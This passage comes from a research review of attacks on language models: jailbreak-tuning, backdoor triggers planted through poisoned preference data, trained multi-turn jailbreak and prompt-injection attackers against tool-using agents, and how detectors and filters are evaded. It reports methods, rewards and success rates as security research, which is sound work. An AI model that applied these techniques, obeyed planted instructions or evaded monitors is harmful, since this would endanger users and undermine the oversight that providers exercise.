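Jailbreak-tuning was at least as effective as any other attack tested on every model. The strongest prompts set helpfulness against safety, the competing objectives that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had described. Models tuned with these prompts scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, while several strong jailbreaks used without any training scored below 0.6. Plain harmful fine-tuning followed by a jailbreak was also less effective than training on the two together.

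Adding text that isn't a jailbreak to the harmful training examples could also strengthen the attack. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, but at least 0.7 when the examples also contained an innocuous instruction about style. Backdoors, in which a particular phrase triggers the bad behaviour, are usually considered dangerous because they are hard to notice. In these tests they sometimes also made the model more harmful, though not consistently on the small open models.

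The claim that models "efficiently" learn to be susceptible rests mainly on the experiments with those open models. With few harmful examples or little training, the strongest jailbreak prompts produced much more harmful models than plain fine-tuning did. With plenty of both, all the methods produced similarly harmful models. The advantage therefore seems to be that the target learns faster, which matters most to an attacker whose data or training is limited, as it is on a commercial service.

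Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in training attacks. If this holds up, developers could find dangerous training attacks by testing prompts, which takes far fewer resources. But Murphy and colleagues had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that worked well as prompts, and they don't know why adding a jailbreak has such a large effect.

Jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse, but fine-tuning may also avoid this problem. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, three of four OpenAI models scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, while GPT-4.1 mini got worse. This evidence is indirect, because MMLU doesn't measure harmful skills and StrongREJECT doesn't check whether a harmful answer is correct. The main experiments also tested only question answering, not agents. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a company releasing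 a fine-tunable model should assume it is also releasing a version with no safeguards. That seems a reasonable planning assumption, since they had no solution to offer.

### Poisoned preference data

An attacker may also be able to interfere with the developer's safety training. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, which learns to predict people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied the case where one of these people is malicious. Their simulated attacker aimed to plant a secret trigger word that would make the finished model comply with any harmful request, while the model behaved normally without it.

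They corrupted different shares of a public preference dataset. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model still preferred the safer answer.

| Share of data poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Half a percent of the data was enough to make the reward model favour harmful answers when the trigger was present. Its ordinary accuracy didn't fall, so a standard test would have missed the problem.

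Getting the trigger into the language model itself was harder. The attacker can mislabel answers while the reward model is learning, but has no direct control over the second stage, when the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The attack took about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, on both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. About 3% was enough if the second stage ran for twice as long, or if the attacker wanted the trigger to work on only one subject.

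When the trigger survived, it also worked on subjects that the poisoned data hadn't covered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data didn't produce this effect, so the generalization came from reinforcement learning, which had also made the attack difficult.

Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the comparisons is probably impractical. Their results suggest that the poisoned share matters more than the number of times the model sees poisoned prompts, so a developer with a million comparisons might have to miss 50,000 bad ones. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that both stages of training use the same prompts. Collecting ratings automatically from chatbot users could make poisoning easier. A filter for harmful text wouldn't solve the problem, because preference data for safety training is supposed to contain harmful requests and answers.

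### What each route requires

| Route | What the attacker controls | How long the change lasts | Whose model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The text of a long prompt | One prompt | Nobody's, since the weights stay the same |
| Fine-tuning service | Training examples and a few settings | As long as the tuned model is available | The customer's private copy |
| Open weights | The whole model | Permanently | Any copy that the attacker makes |
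| Poisoned preferences | Part of the developer's training data | Until the developer removes it by retraining | Every user's, but only the trigger reveals it |

Attacks that use demonstrations need the least access to the model, but the standard many-shot attack still requires a developer interface because it inserts an invented conversation history. Anil and colleagues noted that the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps didn't let users do this.

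If a provider offers a model only through chat, only the provider can change the model's weights. Attacks have to come through prompts, and the safety training stays in place. If the provider finds a weakness, it can retrain the model and protect every user at once. A provider that sells fine-tuning lets customers change the model's behaviour, so it can't assume that its safety training will survive. It has to decide which changes to allow across many private models, and even well-meaning customers can weaken the safeguards.

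Providers usually guard against these attacks by screening the training data. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), they run classifiers over the examples and reject datasets with too much flagged content. Screening can't catch an attack in which each example is harmless on its own. Testing the tuned model with a standard list of harmful requests can also miss an attack, because some models misbehave only on a particular kind of prompt.

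Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent to detect fine-tuning attacks. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and run its own tests. It then rated the risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on five harmless fine-tunes and eight attacks that evaded data screening, and audited each 20 times. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. An agent that could only run a standard safety test detected 19.4%.

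There were only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false alarm rate means a single false alarm. When no false alarms were allowed, the full agent's detection rate fell to 6.2%, although a version with fewer tools still detected 45.3%. Even at the 1% rate, a provider would have many flags to check. If, hypothetically, 100 of 100,000 training jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Some of those false alarms might still be useful, since harmless training can make a model less safe. The provider also still runs the tuned model, so it can monitor requests and answers and withdraw access.

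OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It announced restrictions on May 7, 2026, and plans to end new training jobs on January 6, 2027. Existing active customers can train models until then, and tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum. This will close one route to new attacks, but it doesn't affect models whose weights are public.

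### Defences for open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't inspect the data others train it on or withdraw a modified copy. Researchers have therefore tried to build models whose safeguards survive further training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out that tests of these defences usually fix the amount of training in advance, although an attacker who has the weights can keep training. They tested six defences on four open models, running the same attack for three passes through the harmful data.

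In all 72 runs with a defence, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. On Llama-3.1, at the highest learning rate, the defended models were almost as harmful as the undefended one. But one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the models. Some attacks also restored harmful behaviour only by damaging the model's general abilities, which would make it less useful to an attacker who wants competent help.

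An attacker may not need to train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests five defences, two of which, TAR and SEAM, rest on the assumption that an attacker has to add harmful abilities through fine-tuning. The paper's attacks include abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress refusals, and prefilling, which supplies the first words of the answer. Prefilling exploits the dependence on opening tokens that Qi, Panda and colleagues measured in 2024, so a defence that only makes retraining difficult can leave that weakness in place.

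## Learned attacks on conversations and tool-using agents

Most of the attacks so far consist of one prompt, and they succeed if the target writes something harmful. An attack can also span a conversation, or try to make an AI agent do something, such as send money. When an attack takes several messages, it is harder to tell which ones made it succeed. An agent's action is easier to verify than the harmfulness of an answer, but an untrained attacker rarely triggers the intended action.

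### Credit across turns

Suppose an attacker wants a rye bread recipe from the model that refuses to discuss baking. It asks about the history of bread, the weather, and how bakeries plan their mornings, and finally gets the recipe. The judge gives one reward at the end, and GRPO credits every token equally, so training makes the question about the weather more likely along with the questions that helped. If the attack had failed only because of a bad last message, training would have made the good earlier messages less likely too.

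The number of possible conversations also grows quickly with the number of turns. With four candidate messages at each of five turns, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences, before counting the target's different replies. Long conversations can drift to a harmless subject without any refusal when the target deflects a question and the attacker follows the new subject.

### Planning the whole conversation in advance

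In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to write all its messages before the target answers any of them. This is the success-only attacker that Song and colleagues compared with CoFiBreak. The attacker doesn't have to explore every combination of its own messages and the target's replies. It still gets one reward for the whole plan, so planning ahead reduces the credit problem but doesn't solve it.

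An aligned model usually refuses to write such a plan. Feng and colleagues therefore supply the first characters of the output, so that the model continues instead of refusing, and fine-tune it on what it writes. Without this step, an attacker built on a small Llama model learned nothing. They then train with GRPO. A correctly formatted plan earns 1 point, plus this main reward, which runs from 0 to 1:

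R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

A judge model reads the target's last reply and gives three scores from 0 to 1. One of them, alignment, measures whether the reply answers the original request. Because it multiplies the other scores, a dangerous and detailed answer to a different question receives no reward. Without the alignment score, average success fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. When the researchers rewarded only the absence of refusal phrases, the attacker learned to ask harmless questions, which the targets answered without refusing or saying anything harmful.

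On AdvBench, SEMA succeeded on 80.1% of requests on average, compared with 46.2% for ADV-LLM, the best single-prompt attack tested. But Feng and colleagues used 80% of AdvBench in training, so HarmBench is the better test. Crescendo, in the table below, is an untrained method in which a commercial model gradually escalates the conversation.

| Attack | Messages | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini |
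|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | One | 66.7% | 69.2% | 29.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | One | 30.8% | 21.4% | 15.1% |
| Crescendo | Several | 40.9% | 34.0% | 47.8% |
| SEMA | Several | 74.5% | 70.6% | 79.8% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, SEMA barely beats ADV-LLM, which was trained against a closely related model. SEMA has a large advantage on GPT-4.1-mini, which neither attacker was trained against.

Feng and colleagues also trained versions with different limits on the number of messages. Success rose as the limit increased to seven, then fell at ten, perhaps because their 3-billion-parameter attacker couldn't write ten good messages. The total length of the attacks followed the same pattern, so some of the benefit may come from longer text. On OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, SEMA's advantage on HarmBench nearly disappeared. SEMA and Crescendo both scored 15.1% with one judge, while with another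 SEMA scored 39.0% and Crescendo 35.2%.

In *SEMA-Auto* (2026), the attacker decides how to proceed before each message instead of following a fixed plan, so it can react to unexpected replies. Training keeps the reward that penalises drift.

### Branching at every turn

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) introduced DialTree, or DialTree-RPO, an attacker that reads each reply before it writes the next message. During training, it tries several messages at every turn, so one conversation branches into many. The system discards branches that are badly formatted or off topic and caps the number that remain. A finished conversation receives a reward of 1 if a safety classifier rates any of the target's replies as harmful, and 0 otherwise.

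Branching helps assign credit because the conversations share their early messages. Suppose two conversations about rye bread differ only in the fourth message, and only one leads to the recipe. In a group of these two, GRPO gives the success an advantage of +1 and the failure −1. The two updates roughly cancel for the three shared messages, leaving an update that favours the fourth message that worked over the one that didn't.

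Misplaced credit also taught the attacker to drop the required markers that separate its reasoning from its message. Early in training, about 60% of conversations scored below average, and training penalised every token in them, including the markers. Within 40 training steps, nearly all the attacker's conversations were malformed and the reward had collapsed. The researchers fixed this by exempting the markers from the penalty.

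DialTree trained only against a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Across 12 other models, it succeeded on an average of 81.5% of 200 HarmBench requests, compared with 37.3% for the best earlier multi-turn method and 33.6% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best single-prompt method. On Claude Sonnet 4, DialTree succeeded 71% of the time, and no other method exceeded 26%.

Part of this gain comes from having more chances to get a harmful reply. The target gave a fully harmful reply to the first message in 26.1% of conversations and to the fourth in 60%, and one such reply is enough for the attack to succeed. But extra chances can't explain the whole gain, because PAIR and TAP used around 40 queries per request and did far worse. In smaller experiments on three targets, branching raised the success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average, while removing all pruning lowered it by 25. Success improved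 as conversations grew from one turn to five, then declined slightly at seven. The researchers attribute the decline to a sparse, delayed reward.

It isn't clear whether reading the target's replies makes an attacker more successful. DialTree reached a 90% attack success rate on GPT-4.1-mini and SEMA reached 79.8%, but the studies used different judges and different selections of HarmBench requests. SEMA's evaluation also counted only the last reply.

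### Why agreement is the wrong target for an agent

An injection works only if the agent calls the right tool with the right details, and an agent can sound compliant without doing so. Suppose a planted message tells an email assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the assistant begins with "Sure", it may be agreeing with its own user, or it may go on to use the wrong address.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) argue in *Learning to Inject* that this is why jailbreak optimisers adapt poorly to prompt injection. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, GCG, which optimises for an agreeable opening, succeeded on 23.0% of tasks. A plain injected instruction succeeded on 11.2%, so agreement is a weak but useful signal. Their attack, AutoInject, reached 42.5%. An evolutionary search that also used the outcome of the action reached 40.0%, so on this easy target the choice of signal seems to have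 mattered more than the learning. On banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, AutoInject's lead was wider, at 36.57% to 13.9%.

Most of the results below come from two simulated environments. InjecAgent tests a single decision by an agent with only two tools, the one its user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. AgentDojo simulates email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and checks whether the forbidden action changed anything in the simulation.

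### Training attackers for prompt injection

Against a well-defended agent, nearly every attempt fails, and RL-Hammer, AutoInject and PISmith deal with the sparse reward in different ways.

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker, RL-Hammer, against a robust target and an easy one at the same time. An injection that worked on both targets earned the full reward, and one that worked on only one earned part of it. Training on the easy target first didn't help, because the attacker settled on tricks that worked only on that target. They also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model because it slowed learning.

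On InjecAgent, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5. On AgentDojo, it reached 51% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even when the user directly asks for AgentDojo's malicious tasks, GPT-4o completes only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, so RL-Hammer came fairly close to the practical maximum.

Transfer was uneven. The attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 1% on GPT-5. Joint training doesn't always work either. In *Heads of Security* (2026), an RL-Hammer attacker reached 98.4% on its easy target during training and 3.2% on a model protected by the paper's own defence. Wen and colleagues also observe that a trained attacker often wraps every goal in nearly the same text, a template that someone could reuse without the attacker model.

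AutoInject adds a second model that compares each new suffix with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work. Attempts can therefore receive different rewards even when they all fail. The estimates may be wrong, but removing them lowered the success rate on the GPT-5-nano banking tasks from 36.57% to 25.00%.

In its main experiments, AutoInject trains from scratch for each pair of user task and attacker goal. That makes it closer to search, even though it updates a model's weights. It becomes a learned attack when the attacker reuses a finished suffix elsewhere.

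AutoInject's best-known result is a 21.88% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. That is seven successes on 32 of AgentDojo's hardest task combinations. Five of the six templates tested never worked, and the sixth worked once (3.12%), but each template is a fixed text, while AutoInject could try up to 260 suffixes per combination. The defence can therefore fail, but the sample is too small to estimate how often. On InjecAgent, an RL-Hammer attacker trained on the 8-billion-parameter version reached 99% against the same model, so the environment makes a large difference.

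*PISmith* does not need an easier target. It gives rare successes more weight and rewards the attacker for varied output whenever variety falls too low. This reward for variety is larger while successes are scarce. The attacker trained on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset. With a single attempt, it succeeded 87% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B, averaged over 13 text benchmarks, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 21% for the best search method. PISmith's success rate fell to 57% without the extra weight on rare successes and to 9% without the reward for variety.

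On AgentDojo, PISmith's single-attempt success rate against GPT-5-nano was 24%. Adding training tasks from another benchmark raised it to 52%. A low success rate may therefore mean that the attacker's training was too narrow, not that the target is secure.

All three attacks are black-box, but they differ in what they need to know and how many queries they use.

| Attack | What the attacker model reads | Feedback during training | Queries to the target |
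|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | The malicious goal | Whether each of two targets took the action | About 99,000, calculated from the training schedule on InjecAgent |
| AutoInject | The goal and the user's task | Whether the agent took the action, a second model's comparison and, optionally, whether the user's task succeeded | Up to 260 per task combination |
| PISmith | The goal, the user's task and the surrounding content | Whether the output fulfilled the goal | Fewer in total than the search attacks it was compared with |

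AutoInject needs far fewer queries than RL-Hammer for a single goal, but it needs new queries for each new combination. At its maximum of 260 queries per combination, its total would exceed RL-Hammer's after about 380 combinations.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr also compared how well RL-Hammer and AutoInject transfer to new tasks. They gave RL-Hammer 114 training tasks and 3,900 queries, and gave AutoInject five tasks with at most 260 queries each. On eight new task combinations, AutoInject did better on four of five targets, scoring 48.3% to RL-Hammer's 25.0% on GPT-4o-mini, for example. However, 3,900 queries is a small fraction of what RL-Hammer originally used, so it may have been undertrained. The reused suffixes also disrupted the agent's work for its user. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed the user's task only 6.7% of the time, compared with 50.0% without an attack, and a user might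 well notice.

### Talking an agent into using its tools

Slingshot, the attacker that Nellessen and Kachman trained, talks openly to another agent, the operator, which has access to tools such as email and banking. Slingshot has no tools of its own and tries to get the operator to take an action that the operator would normally refuse. This makes it closer to a jailbreak than to a prompt injection that hides instructions in a document. Nellessen and Kachman call it a tag-along attack because the attacker depends on the operator's privileges.

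Slingshot's 575 tasks in AgentDojo are variations on handwritten scenarios, with different names, details and wording. The training set was 70 tasks on which an untrained attacker succeeded 6% to 20% of the time and most failures were refusals. The test set was 41 harder, held-out tasks, on which the untrained attacker succeeded at most 6% of the time and over 80% of failures were refusals. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the operator was a 32-billion-parameter one. As with RL-Hammer, training used an easier and a harder target, here the same operator without and with a warning to be vigilant. Training used no examples of successful attacks and took 156 GPU-hours.

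| Result on the 41 test tasks | Untrained attacker | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| Success within ten attempts | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| Attempts that met a refusal | 66.8% | 10.0% |
| Expected attempts to first success, on solved tasks | 52.3 | 1.3 |

The researchers' choice of tasks partly explains the low baseline, but not Slingshot's 67.0%. The last row leaves out tasks that an attacker never solved in 100 attempts. Slingshot must work nearly every time on some tasks and rarely or never on others, because it failed to solve about a fifth of the tasks within ten attempts. With a 67% chance on every task, it would almost never fail ten times in a row. The test tasks may closely resemble the training tasks, because both came from the same pool of variations.

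Slingshot learned to write short, forceful instructions that read more like commands to a computer than like conversation. Nellessen and Kachman had expected it to learn elaborate social engineering. A version limited to one message peaked at 73.1% during training, and one allowed three turns peaked at 77.4%. The one-message version had room for much longer text, but its messages settled at about 70 tokens.

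Slingshot's result shows that persuasion wasn't necessary against this operator, but persuasion might still work, particularly over a longer conversation. The apparent conflict with DialTree, which gained a lot from longer conversations, may come from their different setups. DialTree had up to five turns to elicit harmful text, while Slingshot had at most three to trigger a tool call.

The researchers then tried the one-message version on other operators without further training. The two middle columns show results for the untrained attacker with neutral instructions and with instructions to attack.

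| Operator | Untrained, neutral | Untrained, told to attack | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (training target) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 26.8% | 45.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
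| Llama 70B | 0.4% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The 56.0% on Gemini overstates how much Slingshot had learned, because the untrained attacker with neutral instructions already reached 40.7%. On the last three models, the trained attacker did worse than the untrained one told to attack, and GPT-5 Nano refused 99.0% of the trained attacker's attempts. A trick that works on one model can evidently make another more likely to refuse. The result on Qwen2.5-72B shows that success wasn't guaranteed even on models from the same family as the training target.

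Meta-SecAlign-8B was much easier to attack than the Llama model it came from. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that training against prompt injection may weaken other safeguards, though they say this needs wider testing. Meta-SecAlign was trained not to follow instructions in a separate input for outside data, but the experiment placed Slingshot's messages in the input for user instructions, so the defence had little chance to help.

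### From simulated tasks to deployed agents

The simulated attacks show that models can make the wrong decision when they have the tools to act on it. The experiments simplify several things that affect whether an attacker could cause the same action in a deployed product.

An outsider usually can't see what someone else's agent did, so an attacker would have to train on a copy of the system and hope the attack transfers. AutoInject and PISmith also write injections using the user's task, which a real attacker may not know. Slingshot receives shortened versions of the operator's tool results, which a real operator might not reveal. Wen and colleagues warn that if an attacker trains directly against a commercial service, the provider may notice the queries and ban the account.

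Deployed agents can also have protections outside the model. AutoInject succeeded on only 12.59% of banking tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers accessed through a service that adds its own filter. But an attacker who can query a filter can train against it. A language model used as a detector caught 85% of RL-Hammer's injections. After Wen and colleagues added evasion to the reward, the detector caught none, and the attack still worked 97% of the time.

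AgentDojo is designed for agents that act immediately. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification first, so the test didn't work properly, and Chen, Zhang and Tramèr suggest that asking for confirmation before sensitive actions could be an effective defence. They didn't test their attack on agents that commit to a plan before reading any untrusted content. Planted text can't change which actions such an agent takes, but the agent is less able to adapt to what it reads.

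## How learned attacks compare with search and templates

Papers that introduce an attack usually compare it with a few older ones, and the new attack nearly always performs best. Shared benchmarks are a better guide because one team runs every attack on the same requests and targets with the same judge. In early 2024, HarmBench provided a common set of requests and a common classifier. The benchmark by Chu and colleagues, later renamed JailbreakRadar, also measured the resources attacks use. But Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and according to their table, 18 assessed attacks only by success rate and none checked whether repeating an attack gives the same result.

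The newer benchmarks cover more but mostly leave out attackers with trained weights. Readers often have to compare trained attackers with templates using results from separate papers, which differ in their judges, requests and numbers of attempts.

### Success on the same models

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models in their Security Cube benchmark, using 200 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o scored the replies, Llama Guard judged them again, and computer science students settled disagreements. Only AutoDAN-Turbo, which saves strategies in a library, is clearly a learned attack. The benchmark includes no trained suffix generators or attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Its target models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B.

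The researchers also tried the attacks on nine of the models with new requests that overlap little with HarmBench, to test whether newer models resist attacks only because their developers trained them on HarmBench. The results show how much an attack's ranking depends on the requests. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published tables.

| Attack | How it works | HarmBench, ten models | HarmBench, nine models | New requests, nine models |
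|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites the request and nests it in a task that people designed | 66.6% | 70.8% | 63.3% |
| ActorBreaker | Leads up to the request over several messages | 61.4% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| LLM-Adaptive (also called LAA) | Adds a random search to a handwritten template | 57.7% | 64.2% | 70.4% |
| CodeAttacker | Puts the request in a fixed code template | 54.6% | 57.4% | 30.9% |
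| GPTFuzzer | Searches by editing human-written templates | 52.2% | 50.9% | 29.0% |
| PAIR | Searches with an attacker model | 50.2% | 49.7% | 58.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Reuses strategies from a library | 40.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |

On HarmBench, an attack built on human-designed strategies came first, and AutoDAN-Turbo came ninth of the 13 attacks. On the new requests, AutoDAN-Turbo came third, ahead of ReNeLLM, and the success rates of the two attacks that depend most on fixed templates fell by almost half.

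The comparison is controlled but imprecise. The new set seems to contain only about 50 requests, since nearly all its success rates are multiples of 2%. The published tables also contradict each other. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on o1-mini with the new requests is 66% in one table and 36% in another, and GPTFuzzer's on Qwen2.5-7B is 30% in one and 78% in the other. AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM tie at about 64% if the second table's figures are used wherever they are available. The benchmark gives no good reason to think that either a learned library or well-designed human strategies work better.

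Success rates also vary widely between targets, which the averages don't show. ReNeLLM succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on none of those to Qwen2.5-Max. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on at least 91% of requests to six of the models and on at most 5% of those to the other four. The ranking of attacks can therefore depend on which models are tested.

### Attempts and rankings

The number of attempts can also change a ranking. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attack that works 5% of the time can therefore appear better than one that works 50% of the time if the first gets 20 attempts and the second gets one.

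That calculation assumes every request is equally hard. Suppose instead, using invented numbers, that half the requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half never succeed. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 5%, but extra attempts help much less.

| Attempts per request | All requests at 5% | Half at 10%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 32.6% |
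| 20 | 64.2% | 43.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

Best-of-N jailbreaking relies entirely on repeated attempts. The attacker makes random changes to a refused prompt, such as swapping letters or changing capitals, and sends one version after another until something works. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models its success rate after N attempts as the average over all requests of:

1 − (1 − p_b)ᴺ

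p_b is the chance that a single random version of request b succeeds. Earlier researchers had found that success follows a power law in N, which would let a developer forecast a long attack by extending a straight line on a log-log graph. Biroli argues that the line curves. In Biroli's model, −log p_b follows roughly a bell curve across requests, so the attack succeeds on easy requests first and the remaining ones are increasingly hard. With parameters fitted to at most 100 attempts, the model predicted the results of up to 10,000.

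The success rate for one attempt is a poor forecast of success over many attempts. According to the fitted values, a typical request succeeds on about 6% of attempts against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 5% against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. By the same fit, about 14% of the requests would still have failed on Llama after 100 attempts but only 3% on Qwen, because the requests to Llama vary much more in difficulty. These figures don't show which model is safer, because Biroli mostly used random noise in the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires white-box access, and chose the amount of noise separately for each model. A test with character changes followed the same general pattern.

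Best-of-N came last in Security Cube, with an average success rate of 18.1%. It used only about 28,800 tokens per request on Llama-3-8B, which would be fewer than three tokens per attempt in a run of 10,000. The benchmark must have allowed far fewer attempts, so its result is weak evidence of how often Best-of-N would succeed in a long run.

Query limits may also explain why PAIR beat AutoDAN-Turbo on HarmBench. In the AutoDAN-Turbo paper, the two methods performed about equally well at 10 queries per request, and AutoDAN-Turbo pulled far ahead only after PAIR had stopped improving. Xu and colleagues capped multi-turn attacks at 20 turns per trial. If this cap applied to both methods, the trials would have ended before AutoDAN-Turbo's library could help much.

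### Whether the attacker needs training

An attacker that can make enough attempts may not need to learn anything. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty et al., 2026) tests this with an attack called LIAR. LIAR uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that never had safety training, to sample many continuations of the harmful request, each up to 30 tokens long. It sends each one to the target and does not refine them further. LIAR is a very simple search attack because it trains nothing and carries nothing over from one request to the next.

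The main comparison uses 104 AdvBench requests and averages results over six open models. AdvPrompter's main selling point was its speed after training. Both it and the attack it is compared with write readable suffixes, so they differ mainly in whether the suffix writer has learned from earlier attacks.

| Attack | Preparation | Time per suffix | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
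| GCG | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 86.4% | – | – |
| AutoDAN | 1 minute | 14 minutes | 80.9% | – | – |
| AdvPrompter | 22 hours | 0.128 seconds | 46.0% | 73.4% | 87.0% |
| LIAR | 37 seconds | 0.078 seconds | 32.7% | 60.0% | 79.5% |

Training improved success at every number of attempts, but LIAR with 100 attempts did better than AdvPrompter with ten. Writing 100 suffixes for each of the 104 requests would take LIAR about 14 minutes, including preparation, and waiting for the target's replies would add about half an hour at the speed measured on Vicuna-7B. AdvPrompter needs 22 hours before its first attack, and GCG needs about 26 hours to attack all 104 requests. A red team with its own copy of the target could reasonably skip the training. An attacker who has to send 10,400 prompts to a commercial service might run into a rate limit or a ban.

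The judge was lenient because it only checked for refusal phrases, and Beetham and colleagues applied it to about the first 30 tokens of each reply. AdvPrompter's developers had checked 150. On Vicuna-7B, checking 150 tokens lowered LIAR's success rate within 100 attempts from 96.2% to 87.5%. The judge could also count a harmless answer to an altered request as a success, as it could in AdvPrompter's own tests.

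On newer models, the value of training varied. The researchers trained AdvPrompter only on Vicuna-7B and gave both attacks 100 attempts.

| Target | AdvPrompter | LIAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 58.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 36.5% |

AdvPrompter has a large advantage on GPT-4.1, even though it was never trained on that model. Its training evidently contributed something that a hundred random continuations couldn't replace.

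Beetham and colleagues also prove a bound on how far their method falls short of the best possible attacker:

gap ≤ KL(ρ* ‖ ρ₀) / (N − 1)

- ρ₀ is the distribution of suffixes that the untrained model writes.
- ρ* is the distribution that the best possible attacker would write.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, the same measure of drift that appears in reinforcement learning.
- N is the number of samples.

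The proof replaces each suffix's score with the logarithm of its rank. A suffix's rank is the share of the untrained model's suffixes that score no higher. The bound on the gap in this measure approaches zero as N grows, but training can still help because a small gap can coincide with a large difference in success rates. The best of 100 samples will typically rank in about the top 1%. If only one suffix in a million works, a suffix in the top 1% will almost certainly fail. Training is most useful in this case because it can make the one-in-a-million suffix common.

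The Slingshot experiment supports this. On tasks where the untrained attacker almost always failed, training made it much better at persuading agents to use their tools. Both this experiment and the LIAR comparison are controlled, and they suggest that training adds little when random attempts often succeed and much more when they rarely do.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* tests gradient, reinforcement learning, search and human attacks on 12 defences, but it doesn't rank the attacks. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence was robust, and one successful adaptive attack is enough to show that it isn't, so they chose the attack they thought most likely to break it. They also mostly followed each defence's original tests, so the benchmarks differ between defences.

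As a result, only one defence, RPO, was tested against both a learned attack and a gradient search. RPO adds text to the prompt, optimised to prevent harmful answers. On HarmBench requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. Both rates are close to the maximum, so the two-point difference is weak evidence of which method is stronger. The budgets also differed. The reinforcement learning attack had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request, while the gradient attack followed the original GCG, which evaluates hundreds of candidates at every step.

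The paper never tested reinforcement learning and its search attack against the same defence. It used reinforcement learning against RPO, circuit breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, and search against the other eight, all of which it tested on prompt injection tasks in AgentDojo. Reinforcement learning's 100% success rate against circuit breakers therefore can't be compared with search's 71% against the PIGuard detector on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

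The AgentDojo results without any added defence allow a direct comparison between search and a template. The template is a fixed text supplied with AgentDojo, and the search could use up to 800 queries for each task.

| Target | Fixed template | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
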